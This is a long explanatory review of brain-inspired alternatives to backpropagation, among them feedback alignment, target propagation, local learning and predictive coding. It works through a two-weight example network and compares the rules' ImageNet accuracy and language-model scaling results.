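loss = ½ · (100a² + b²)

Starting from a = 1 and b = 10, the loss is 100 and the gradient is (100, 10). The loss curves 100 times more sharply along a than along b, so the step size has to stay below 0.02 or a will overshoot by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, one step takes a to 0 and b to 9.9, and the loss falls to 49. After that, each step reduces b by only 1%, so cutting the loss to a hundredth of that value takes about 230 more steps.

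Newton's method instead divides each entry of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. The step becomes (100/100, 10/1) = (1, 10), which takes both weights straight to 0, the lowest point. Its alignment with the gradient is only about 0.2, so the formula above guarantees just 4% of the gradient's progress, although the step removes the whole loss. The formula uses one curvature bound for all directions and so doesn't account for how little the loss curves along b.

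Newton's method is impractical for large networks because a full description of the curvature takes about N² numbers for N weights, or a trillion for a million weights. Engineers use simpler corrections. Adam, a widely used training method, scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which only loosely reflects curvature. In Qin and Huang's experiments with forward gradients, networks trained with Adam learned, while those trained with plain SGD did no better than random guessing.

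Networks trained by backpropagation therefore often don't follow the exact gradient either. They compute it and then change its direction. A brain-like rule could also gain from changing direction, for instance if synapses adapted their own step sizes, so low alignment with the gradient would not by itself show that the rule learns badly.

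## How close do feedback alignment, target propagation and layer-by-layer learning come?

Weight perturbation avoids the backward path but is far too noisy to train a large network from scratch. Other brain-like rules give each neuron a teaching signal, and Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, classifies them by where that signal comes from. The signal can be an error sent back through connections that are not copies of the forward ones, a target for the layer's activity, or a score the layer computes itself. On image recognition, some of these rules come within one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy, while others do little better than guessing.

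### Sending the error back through random connections

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in the mid-2010s, sends the error back layer by layer as backpropagation does, except that it uses fixed random connections. A step takes the same amount of arithmetic as a backpropagation step, about three forward passes.

In the two-weight network, where w1 is 2, w2 is 3 and the target is 5, suppose the return connection has a fixed strength b = 1. With a step size of 0.01, w2 still falls to 2.98, but w1 falls only to 1.99, compared with 1.97 under backpropagation. The output drops from 6 to 5.93 instead of 5.87. The error shrinks more slowly than with backpropagation, but it still shrinks because b and w2 are both positive.

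A random return connection has the wrong sign half the time. Suppose the network starts with w1 = 0 and w2 = −1, with b still 1 and the target still 5. The output is 0 and the error is −5. Since w2 is negative, w1 ought to fall, but the feedback raises it, and the loss climbs from 12.5 to about 15.4. The change in w2 is proportional to the error times the hidden unit's activity, which is positive because the feedback pushed w1 up. So w2 rises too, crossing zero when w1 reaches about 1.41. After that, both weights move in the right direction. With small steps, the network ends at w1 ≈ 2.46 and w2 ≈ 2.03, which multiply to 5.

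Each change in w1 is proportional to b times the error, and each change in w2 to w1 times the same error. For small steps, this keeps one quantity fixed throughout training:

b · w2 − ½ · w1² = constant

When w1 moves away from zero, b · w2 has to rise, so w2 moves toward the sign of b. The feedback weight stays fixed, and the forward weight adapts until the feedback is roughly right. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, describe the same process in full networks, where the returning error comes to approximate the true gradient as the forward weights align. Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, derived a conservation law that explains how the alignment persists.

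Alignment constrains the forward weights, which have to solve the task and also resemble a random matrix. A layer with more weights than the task needs can do both, but a convolutional layer has much less freedom because it reuses a small set of weights across the image. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* that such a layer amounts to a large matrix with a regular repeating structure, which a random matrix cannot reproduce.

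Direct feedback alignment (DFA) sends the output error directly to every layer, so the layers can be updated in parallel. Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, showed that when shallow networks learn this way, their weights first align with the feedback. They also noted that DFA can train Transformers, the networks behind language models, but fails on convolutional networks.

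DFA can need less arithmetic than backpropagation when the output is small. Between two layers of 1,000 units, backpropagation needs a million multiplications to pass the error back. With ten outputs, DFA needs only 10,000, so a training step takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes instead of three. DFA then learns more per operation if its alignment is above the 0.82 calculated earlier. With many outputs, DFA can need more arithmetic than backpropagation. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 units has about 200,000 units, so feedback from 1,000 output categories takes about 200 million multiplications, while sending the error back through a typical convolution of that size takes about 116 million.

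### Feedback that follows the forward weights

Sign symmetry gives each return connection the sign of its forward partner but a standard size. If w2 is 3 or 0.1, the error returns through +1, and if w2 is −3, it returns through −1. The returned error always has the right sign in the two-weight network, but it may not in a larger one, where a hidden unit adds up errors from many units and the sizes of the weights affect the sign of the sum. For weights that follow a bell curve, the cosine between the weights and their signs is √(2/π), or about 0.8. Each step takes the same arithmetic as backpropagation.

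A brain would still need some way of matching the signs. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) suggests that chemical signals could guide the wiring during development. Weights would then have to keep their signs throughout learning. Dale's law, under which a neuron either excites or inhibits its targets, would help with this.

The Kolen-Pollack rule, from 1994, also lets the return connection learn its size. The forward connection from the hidden unit to the output unit changes by the hidden activity times the output error. The return connection joins the same two units, so both signals are available there and it can make the same change. If the forward weight w2 starts at 3 and the return weight b at 1, the difference between them stays at 2 as they learn. If both also decay by 0.1% per step, the difference halves about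 every 700 steps, whatever the data.

Computing the changes to the return connections separately adds about one forward pass, for a total of four. The more serious problem is biological: the forward and return weights end up nearly identical, whereas Li and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, estimated from recordings of cortical neurons that the correlation between forward and return strengths is only about 0.2.

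A weight mirror is a circuit that measures the forward weights. In a separate phase, it injects noise into one layer and lets the next layer respond. If the hidden unit receives +1, the output unit responds with 3, and if it receives −1, with −3. The product of noise and response is 3 both times, so a return connection that accumulates this product drifts toward w2. In a larger network, noise from other units adds scatter that averages out. Mirroring a layer takes about twice as much work as a forward pass through it, so a network that mirrored every layer once per training step would need about five passes per step. Li and Benna doubt that brains have a separate mirror phase for each layer.

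Li and Benna's own rule, product feedback alignment, doesn't require individual pairs of forward and feedback connections to match. The error passes through fixed random connections into an extra population of neurons, then through learnable connections to the layer below. Only the product of these two sets of connections has to match the forward weights. If the extra population is k times as large as the layer above, the cosine of the angle between the combined path and the forward weights is about 1/√(1 + 1/k). Li and Benna used k = 10, which gives a cosine of 0.95, or an angle of about 18 degrees, and they measured the same angle in a trained network.

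All these extra connections add arithmetic. In a network of equal, fully connected layers, each step takes about as much arithmetic as 32 forward passes, nearly 11 times as much as backpropagation. With typical 3 by 3 convolutions, it takes about 8 times as much as backpropagation.

### Targets instead of errors

Target propagation gives each layer a target activity. It learns an approximate inverse of each layer, which estimates the layer's input from its output. If w2 = 3, the exact inverse is dividing by 3, so an output target of 5 gives the hidden unit a target of 5/3, or about 1.67. The hidden unit's activity is 2, so w1 should fall. This update needs only signals local to the layer.

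The resulting step is Newton's step, not an approximation of the gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the error by 3 to get the hidden unit's error, while target propagation divides it by 3. The loss as a function of the hidden activity has a slope of 3 times the error and a curvature of 9, and dividing the slope by the curvature gives a third of the error. With exact inverses, this could in principle be a better step than the gradient.

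In practice the inverses are inexact. Suppose the learned inverse multiplies by 0.5 instead of dividing by 3. The hidden target becomes 2.5, which would push w1 the wrong way. Difference target propagation corrects for this by applying the inverse to both the actual output and the target, then shifting the current activity by the difference between the results. The hidden target is then 2 − 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · 5 = 1.5, which is in the right direction even though the inverse is wrong.

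The correction does not restore lost information. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has only ten possible output targets, and an inverse cannot determine from the label "dog" what a thousand hidden units should do for a particular picture of a dog. The original version of difference target propagation therefore used an ordinary gradient for the last hidden layer.

Counting the steps in the published algorithm gives about seven forward passes per training step, a little over twice as many as backpropagation. One is for the forward computation, two for inverting the output and the target, three for training the inverses and one for updating the forward weights.

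### Layers that learn on their own

Other rules send nothing back from the output. In one common design, each layer gets its own small classifier and learns to make that classifier accurate. The layers aren't trained to work together, so an early layer may discard information that a later one needs.

Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on "negative" data, such as a picture paired with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its goodness score, the sum of its squared activities, on real data and lower it on negative data. In the two-weight network, the hidden unit's goodness is 2² = 4, and the method would raise w1 for a real example and lower it for a negative one without using w2. Each step has two forward passes and two sets of weight changes, which together take about as much computation as four passes.

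A more recent attempt, dendritic localized learning (2025), uses a model of a neuron that draws on dendrites, the branches where real neurons receive their inputs. It updates each connection using only signals available at that place and time.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Researchers mostly compare these rules on three sets of pictures. MNIST contains small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories. ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy here is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly on its first guess.

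*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) made the first such comparison on ImageNet. It used locally connected networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights instead of sharing them. This is closer to biology, because the brain has no known way to keep many separate synapses equal.

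| Rule (best version) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 67.6% | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 98.7% | 62.6% | 6.9% |
| Difference target propagation | 98.5% | 60.5% | 1.7% |
| The same, with no gradient at all | 98.1% | 54.3% | 0.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 98.0% | 55.6% | ran out of memory |

The differences on MNIST were negligible, but on ImageNet feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Longer training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the networks had up to 500 passes through the data. To test their explanation for target propagation's weakness, Bartunov and colleagues added 512 output units that carried extra information about the hidden layer. This raised the accuracy of the version without gradients from 54% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

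Backpropagation itself scored only 28.6%, because networks without shared weights need so much memory that they have to be small. Bartunov and colleagues also chose network designs that suited target propagation, although they searched for settings separately for each rule. They thought it premature to conclude that target propagation cannot work on ImageNet, partly because standard network designs favour backpropagation.

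Xiao and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with ordinary convolutional networks. On ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design, backpropagation reached 66.9% accuracy, sign symmetry 62.1% and feedback alignment 9.5%. Feedback alignment improved to 27.0% when the last layer used exact feedback. Plain feedback alignment therefore still performed poorly in a better network, but using the signs of the forward weights recovered most of the accuracy.

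Rules that learn the feedback weights did better still. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) introduced weight mirrors and reported that both they and the Kolen-Pollack rule learn ImageNet "about as well as backprop does". In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, weight mirrors reached 76.6% on ResNet-50 and Kolen-Pollack 76.1%, against 77.1% for backpropagation. Li and Benna's rule reached 68.46% on ResNet-18, and a version whose random connections do not distort the error reached 69.30%, against 69.69% for backpropagation.

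Recent work has mostly tried to fix DFA, because it lets layers learn at the same time. Caillon and colleagues randomly nudge a layer's activity during the forward pass, calculate how the output responds, and adjust the layer's feedback connections toward that response. They also add one ordinary backpropagation step, on a single batch, in each pass through the data. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, this was about one batch in 195.

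Those rare exact steps raised plain DFA's accuracy in that setting from 20.9% to 59.8%, and that of Caillon and colleagues' rule from 24.3% to 64.8%. Backpropagation reached 68.7%. On VGG-16, a convolutional network without ResNet's shortcuts between layers, DFA did no better than guessing, at 1%, while the new rule with exact steps reached 56.9% and backpropagation 70.3%. Caillon and colleagues report that their method needs about as much arithmetic as backpropagation, because extra forward calculation replaces most of the backward work. Their unoptimised program took 6 to 20% longer per step. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) describes the approach as nonlocal, which makes it a better engineering proposal than a model of a synapse.

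Lin and colleagues attach a small network to each hidden layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's activity. They use this small network's slope at the current activity as the feedback, so the feedback changes from picture to picture, as backpropagation's does. On ImageNet with ResNet-32, this raised accuracy from 44.2% with DFA to 61.3%, against 69.2% for backpropagation. With a small vision Transformer, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 66.3%, against 73.6% for backpropagation.

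Lin and colleagues split each of these networks into three blocks and still used backpropagation inside each block. When they split ResNet-32 into 16 blocks instead of four on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.5%, while backpropagation through the whole network reached 68.0%. Their reported timings assume that all layers compute at once. The method needs more total arithmetic than backpropagation because the attached networks also need training.

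*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* tabulates the largest result for each family of rules, from a literature search that ended in June 2026. The table below combines its figures with those from the original experiments and adds the operation counts worked out above.

| Rule | Largest test | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Operations per step (backpropagation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | about 1.7 |
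| Kolen-Pollack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% | about 1.3 |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.5% | 69.7% | about 8 |
| Sign symmetry | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.1% | 66.9% | 1 |
| Forward-Forward (2025 variant) | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% (ResNet-50) | about 1.3 |
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, locally connected | 6.9% | 28.6% | 1 |
| Target propagation | ImageNet, locally connected | 1.7% | 28.6% | about 2.3 |

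The operation counts assume that every rule takes the same number of steps. Dendritic localized learning is competitive with backpropagation on CIFAR and on small subsets of ImageNet, but has no result on the full dataset. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, which let a network settle before its weights change, also come close to backpropagation on smaller tasks but have no result on full ImageNet. Spiking networks have reached 85.65% on ImageNet when trained by backpropagation with a smooth stand-in for the spike, so spikes are not the main obstacle.

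### Does a rule have to recover the gradient?

The learning rules that come closest to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet are those whose feedback is most like backpropagation's. Li and Benna's ResNet-18 experiments give the clearest evidence, because all the networks had the same design. Accuracy was 69.7% with exact feedback, 69.3% when the combined feedback path matched the forward weights almost exactly, 68.5% when the cosine between them was about 0.95, and 64.6% with sign symmetry, where the cosine is about 0.8 or lower. Caillon and colleagues' results also support this, since using exact gradients on about 0.5% of batches nearly tripled the accuracy of direct feedback alignment on ResNet-20.

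But most of these rules are designed to imitate the gradient, so the ones that imitate it well naturally behave like backpropagation. Their success shows that a close copy of the gradient works, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of rules. Target propagation had a reason to do better than the gradient and failed because its inverses were poor, so its failure is little evidence against a rule with good inverses.

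Some results also fit the pattern badly. Xiao and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet and reached 52.4% accuracy with sign symmetry and 50.9% with backpropagation. If each layer's feedback had a cosine of 0.8 with the correct feedback, and the mismatches in different layers were unrelated, the cosines would multiply, leaving only about 0.2 after the seven layers between AlexNet's output and its first layer. Either the forward weights adapt so that the true alignment is much higher, or a network can learn well from a rather poor gradient. Adaptation of the kind seen in feedback alignment is not the explanation, because the angle between forward and feedback weights did not shrink during training.

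Lin and colleagues found another partial exception. Their attached networks, which model the later layers, got steadily better at predicting the labels during training, but the alignment between their feedback and backpropagation's stayed about the same. That alignment was higher than in other DFA methods throughout training, which may still explain why their rule did better.

Cosines also don't measure the size of the error signal. If the feedback connections are weaker than the forward ones, errors shrink at every layer and the early layers hardly learn, even if the direction is right. In Li and Benna's MNIST networks, the ratio of feedback to forward strength was close to the ideal of 1 for their own rule, but between 0.3 and 1.1 for feedback alignment. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) therefore also evaluates feedback alignment by how stable its scale is. *Benchmarking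 the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (2021) found that the training method matters too, with networks trained with Adam ending up with better-aligned weights than those trained with SGD.

A learning rule may also need only part of the gradient. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, propose that an error signal with few dimensions may be enough, because most tasks have few outputs. A network with ten outputs has at most ten independent errors to send back for each picture, however many hidden units receive them. If such a signal is also enough for large tasks, a brain would need far fewer return connections than backpropagation uses.

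Kolen-Pollack takes about a third more arithmetic per step than backpropagation and scores one percentage point lower on ImageNet. So if a brain could carry signed errors back through its layers, and its return connections could learn to match its forward ones, it would lose little even if they didn't match at first. The recordings from cortex suggest that they do not match, at least between directly connected pairs of neurons. Product feedback alignment fits those recordings better but takes about eight times as many operations. Li and Benna hope to find a biologically plausible way for its fixed random connections to learn too, which could reduce the size of the extra population.

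All of these successful rules still depend on an error that starts at the output and reaches every layer. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* sets a test for rules without such an error, which is to match backpropagation on all of ImageNet, or on a GPT-type language model, with comparable computation. The survey found no rule that had done this.

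## Does the gap close or widen as language models grow?

The ImageNet scores in the previous section can't show whether a weaker learning rule is worth using. If a rule needs a third less computation but ends up slightly less accurate, its users could use the saved computation to train a larger network or train on more data, which might more than make up for the lost accuracy. To find out, researchers have to train models of several sizes with each rule and compare the best results the rules achieve with the same amount of computation.

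A scaling law summarises those results as a curve. For language models, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls roughly as a power of the computation C spent on training:

loss = k · C^α

The exponent α is negative, and k sets the overall level. Reducing the compute a rule needs by a constant factor lowers k but leaves α unchanged. So a rule that needs less compute but has a worse exponent may do better on small budgets, but it does worse once budgets are large enough.

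### Direct feedback alignment in GPT-style models

*Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to test how the gap changes with model size for an alternative to backpropagation. The alternative was direct feedback alignment (DFA), which sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random connections. The researchers trained GPT-style Transformers with 57 million to 509 million weights on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text, and tuned the settings separately for each learning rule. As a baseline, they also trained models in which only the top layer learned and the rest kept their random starting weights.

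They estimate compute from the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens, D. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2ND operations in total. The backward pass takes about twice that, so training with backpropagation takes 6ND. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) needs only about 4ND, because one small random projection shared by all layers replaces the work of sending the errors back. For the largest model, DFA takes 6.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and backpropagation takes 9.2 × 10¹⁹.

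Filipovich and colleagues also considered a more generous figure of 2ND. DFA can update the layers at the same time, which might keep the chips busier. Large training runs already reached about half of their chips' theoretical speed, so full use of the chips could at most halve the effective compute.

They made four changes to help DFA:

- They took the error just before the final output layer instead of after it. This shrank the error from 51,200 numbers, one for each possible token, to between 576 and 1,408.
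- They used DFA only to deliver an error to the top of each Transformer block, which consists of an attention layer and the fully connected layers after it. Inside the block they used ordinary backpropagation.
- On the way back, they ignored the shortcut connections that carry signals around each layer. The feedback then had to pass through the fully connected layers before it reached the attention layer, which learns poorly from direct feedback.
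- They kept the usual function at each unit in the forward pass, but on the way back they used the slope of a smoother one.

This version of DFA uses backpropagation inside each block, so it takes about 6ND operations, the same as full backpropagation. Filipovich and colleagues counted only 4ND, to give DFA the best possible case.

Backpropagation nevertheless reached a lower loss at every budget, even when they charged DFA only 2ND, and the gap widened as the budget grew. DFA did beat the baseline, so the deeper layers were learning something useful. Cutting the loss by 10% takes 0.9^(1/α) times as much computation, which gives the last column of this table:

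| What learns | Exponent α | Computation needed to cut the loss by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, by backpropagation | −0.071 | about 4.4 times as much |
| All layers, by DFA | −0.040 | about 14 times as much |
| Top layer only | −0.019 | about 260 times as much |

The same exponents show why needing less computation doesn't help DFA much. If DFA takes a third less computation, using the savings for more training lowers its loss by only about 1.6%. If it takes two thirds less, its loss falls by about 4.3%. For each tenfold increase in backpropagation's computation, DFA needs about a 60-fold increase to reduce its loss by the same proportion. A threefold advantage in computation would therefore disappear after backpropagation's computation grew roughly fourfold.

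Filipovich and colleagues tested only DFA, and only on Transformers. They noted that Transformers are hard to train even with backpropagation and that DFA may do better in simpler networks. They also had not fully explored training schedules and network shapes, although they doubted that doing so would close so large a gap. The largest language models now have about 2,000 times as many weights as their largest model, and the exponents may not hold at that size.

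The result is also weak evidence about how better learning rules would scale. On ImageNet, rules that learn their feedback connections, such as Kolen-Pollack, did far better than DFA. If feedback quality matters as much in language, those rules should have a better exponent than DFA, but nobody appears to have measured it.

### What researchers have tried since

Nobody appears to have retested the 2022 result on DFA with new scaling laws. The largest later demonstration involved several of the same researchers. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used a device that scatters laser light to carry out DFA's random projection. They trained a Transformer with 1.07 billion weights, of which 330 million received the DFA signal directly. Under settings that suited DFA, DFA on ordinary chips reached about the same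 final loss as backpropagation. The optical version learned somewhat more slowly.

But the training text contained only about 1.2 million tokens, 25,000 times fewer than in the 2022 study, and the model processed 24 tokens at a time. The model had almost 900 weights for every token of text, so the experiment shows that the method runs at that size, but not how its loss falls with more computation. More recently, Lin and colleagues tested their improved version of DFA on image recognition and measured how closely it resembles neural data, but did not test it on language.

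Predictive coding, in which a network's activities settle before its weights change, has only recently been used to train language models. In October 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* still described it as unknown whether standard Transformers could learn this way. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) trained a Transformer on simple stories and Wikipedia articles. Stacking many layers weakens the error signal in predictive coding, so they connected a few layers in a loop instead. Their model matched a looped network of the same size trained by a more conventional gradient method. This is a much easier test than matching the best Transformer that backpropagation could train with the same number of operations.

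Other experiments are similarly hard to extrapolate. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) trained a small Transformer on Shakespeare, one character at a time, using random search without gradients. After 48 hours, the model predicted 47% of characters correctly, and its text looked like a play but contained made-up words. *Breaking Chains with Trees* (2026) trained networks of up to 36 layers without sending errors through the whole network, but only on a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

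*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) concerns a different part of credit assignment, tracing an error back to earlier moments. It describes a language model trained without this step. The model's loss on English text was 0.75 to 1.05, compared with about 0.65 for a model trained with the step. The model trained without it could also no longer match concepts between languages when translating. The experiments were preliminary, and the model was not designed for this kind of training.

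### Cutting the gradient in a few places

The best evidence on larger models comes from local learning, which here means a milder form of the layer-by-layer training in the previous section. Researchers split a Transformer into segments of several layers, use exact backpropagation within each segment and block errors from passing between segments. Each segment except the last learns through a small extra network that predicts the next token. The researchers discard these extra networks after training.

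Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 125 million and 400 million weights this way, with 20 tokens of text per weight. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, trained models of up to 2 billion weights, each on 15 billion tokens. Each study compared the rules on equal amounts of text but not equal amounts of computation, so neither measures learning per operation directly.

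The 2022 exponent for backpropagation gives a rough way to convert a difference in loss into a difference in computation. With 400 million weights and four segments, for example, local learning's loss was 3.1% higher than backpropagation's. Backpropagation could have reached that higher loss with about two-thirds of the computation it used, while local learning used 1.39 times as much as backpropagation did. Local learning therefore needed about 2.1 times as many operations for the same result. The table gives this estimate for both studies. Moon and colleagues gave each segment its own output layer, which turns the segment's activity into predictions, while Yin and colleagues used a shared one. The figures for Moon and colleagues are for their version with one Transformer layer in each extra network.

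| Output layers | Segments | Weights | Extra operations per token | Loss above backpropagation | Operations for the same loss (backpropagation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 125 million | 26% | 1.0% | about 1.5 |
| Separate | 2 | 400 million | 13% | 1.3% | about 1.4 |
| Separate | 4 | 125 million | 78% | 2.8% | about 2.6 |
| Separate | 4 | 400 million | 39% | 3.1% | about 2.1 |
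| Shared | 2 | 340 million | 13% | 1.1% | about 1.3 |
| Shared | 2 | 2 billion | 11% | 1.0% | about 1.3 |
| Shared | 4 | 340 million | 38% | 3.2% | about 2.2 |
| Shared | 4 | 2 billion | 32% | 2.0% | about 1.7 |

Backpropagation learned more per operation in all these cases, but its advantage stayed about the same or shrank as the models grew, whereas its advantage over DFA widened. This is mostly because the extra networks took up a smaller share of the computation in larger models. Each has to score every token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary stayed the same size while the models grew.

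The trend is based on two model sizes in one study and three in the other, and neither group fitted a scaling law. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration once. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the largest models had only about 7.5 tokens of text per weight, compared with 44 for the smallest. This shortage may have limited how well backpropagation did at the largest size and made the gap look smaller than it would with more data. The conversion also uses an exponent taken from different models, although the two backpropagation runs in Moon and colleagues' study imply a similar one, about −0.064.

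### Why the output layer matters in language

Yin and colleagues found that local learning depends heavily on the output layer that carries errors from the possible tokens back to each segment. They compared three output layers for the extra networks: a fixed random one, one that each segment learned for itself, and a read-only copy of the model's real output layer. In small models with 40 million weights, the alignment with backpropagation's gradient was 0.32, 0.52 and 0.70 respectively. Perplexity, which is lower for better models, was 98.9, 75.3 and 70.6, compared with 67.1 for backpropagation.

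In image recognition, a random output layer did about as well as a learned one when there were fewer categories than units feeding the layer. In language models whose vocabulary was 26 to 85 times larger than the number of units, a random output layer raised perplexity by 22 to 31% compared with a learned one. So a learning rule with crude feedback can look adequate on a ten-category image task and still fail in language.

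The shared output layer has a drawback as a model of the brain. Each segment needs a copy of the connection strengths at the far end of the network to send its own errors back. This is the weight transport problem again, although the copy can be out of date. Refreshing it every 50 training steps instead of every step changed perplexity by less than half a percent.

### What happens with more cuts

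With two or four segments, exact gradients still run through many layers, whereas a brain's learning rule would probably have to do without them even between neighbouring layers. Moon and colleagues found that the loss gap more than doubled when they went from two segments to four. They also describe earlier experiments by Laskin and colleagues, in which a six-layer Transformer reached a loss of 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.65 with two segments, 3.68 with three and 3.80 when every layer learned on its own. By the 2022 exponent, backpropagation could have reached 3.80 with about half the computation it used, before counting the extra networks. More segments also require more of these networks. Yin and colleagues calculated that eight segments would need 89% more computation per token at 340 million weights.

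The gap exists partly because earlier segments don't learn to produce information that later ones can use. In Moon and colleagues' four-segment models, the first segment alone predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack, and the later ones added little. Training the first segment to also predict the token after next reduced the gap at 400 million weights from 0.075 to 0.062. Training every segment that has an extra network to do this increased the gap to 0.086, perhaps because the later segments have too few layers above them to use the additional information.

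*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar from Forward-Forward, in which each layer learns to tell real examples from false ones. When all layers learn at once, each layer's input keeps changing as the layers before it change, so its loss stops improving early. Deeper layers also represent different inputs more and more similarly, so adding layers eventually stops helping. With backpropagation, the errors that reach each layer stay varied, and more depth keeps helping. The convergence result applies only near the network's starting weights, and it gives an upper limit on the remaining error without proving that the error must be that large. Wu and colleagues did, however, see learning level off in an experiment.

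Greater width may help close the gap where greater depth does not. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that networks with enough units per layer can learn one layer at a time about as well as with backpropagation. The result is for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, but not for language models. A scaling study of language models that varied width and depth separately would show whether the result carries over and how many operations the extra width takes.

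## What does it cost, and what does it buy, to let a network settle before it learns?

Besides widening a network, another way to spend extra operations on learning is to let the network's activity change before its weights do. In backpropagation, the forward pass sets every unit's activity, and the error changes only the weights. In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the output is pushed toward the correct answer, and all the units readjust over many rounds. The weights change only after the activity stops changing. This readjustment, called settling, replaces the separate backward pass and may make each weight change more useful, but it takes many more operations on a digital computer.

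### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began in neuroscience, as a theory that the retina and cortex predict their own input and pass on the errors. In the version that researchers use to train networks, each layer predicts the activity of the next. Write h_k for the activity of layer k and p_k for the prediction that the layer before it makes. The prediction error is h_k − p_k, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

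E = ½ · Σ (h_k − p_k)²

Settling lowers E by changing the activities while the weights stay fixed. The activities are then held at their settled values, and learning changes the weights to lower E further.

In the two-weight network, where x is 1, w1 is 2 and w2 is 3, the forward pass gives a hidden value of 2 and an output of 6. Training fixes the output at its target, 5, so only the hidden value h can move:

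E = ½ · (h − 2)² + ½ · (5 − 3h)²

At h = 2, the hidden unit's prediction error is 0 and the output's is 5 − 6 = −1. The slope of E with respect to h is the hidden error minus 3 times the output error, or 0 − 3(−1) = 3, so reducing h lowers E. With a settling step size of 0.05, h goes from 2 to 1.85, then to 1.775, and each step halves the remaining distance to 1.7. At h = 1.7, the hidden error is −0.3 and the output error is −0.1, so the slope is 0 and h stops changing.

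Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the signal at its sending end. That gives −0.3 · 1 = −0.3 for w1 and −0.1 · 1.7 = −0.17 for w2, while backpropagation would give −3 and −2. The predictive coding change is about a tenth as large but points in almost the same direction, with an alignment of 0.997.

The weight update is local because both numbers are available at the synapse. The settling step is less local because it uses w2 = 3 to carry the output error back to the hidden unit, which is the weight transport problem again. Seely and Gould (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* that some variants avoid this problem.

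Once the network has settled, each layer's error equals the next layer's error times the weight between them, which is the rule backpropagation uses. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) describes this as reproducing backpropagation's errors, but in the example, settling has shrunk the output error from −1 to −0.1 and moved the hidden value from 2 to 1.7. Predictive coding gives backpropagation's gradient only when settling barely changes the activity.

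Widening a predictive coding network can bring the gradient of its energy at rest close to the gradient of the ordinary loss. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) uses the fact that in a linear network, the energy at rest equals the loss divided by a number s that depends on the weights. In the two-weight network, the loss is 0.5 and s is 1 + 3² = 10, so the resting energy is 0.05. Because s changes with the weights, lowering the energy is not quite the same as lowering the loss. With weights and learning rates scaled so that training stays stable, s approaches 1 as the network widens, and the relative difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

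The proof covers linear networks, but experiments showed the same pattern in nonlinear ones, including a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet and a 12-block Transformer on Shakespeare's text. The alignment was nearly perfect when the networks were much wider than deep and had enough time to settle. Each network trained for only 100 steps, so the experiments don't measure how well the networks would eventually learn.

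### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, works with any system that comes to rest at a minimum (or other stationary point) of an energy. It compares two resting states. In the free state, the system receives the input and settles without seeing the answer. In the nudged state, a weak extra force pulls the output toward the answer. If C is the loss and β a small number that sets the strength of the nudge, the nudged system settles on the total energy

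F = E + β · C

The gradient for a weight is then approximately the slope of F with respect to that weight in the nudged state minus the same slope in the free state, all divided by β. Both slopes are local.

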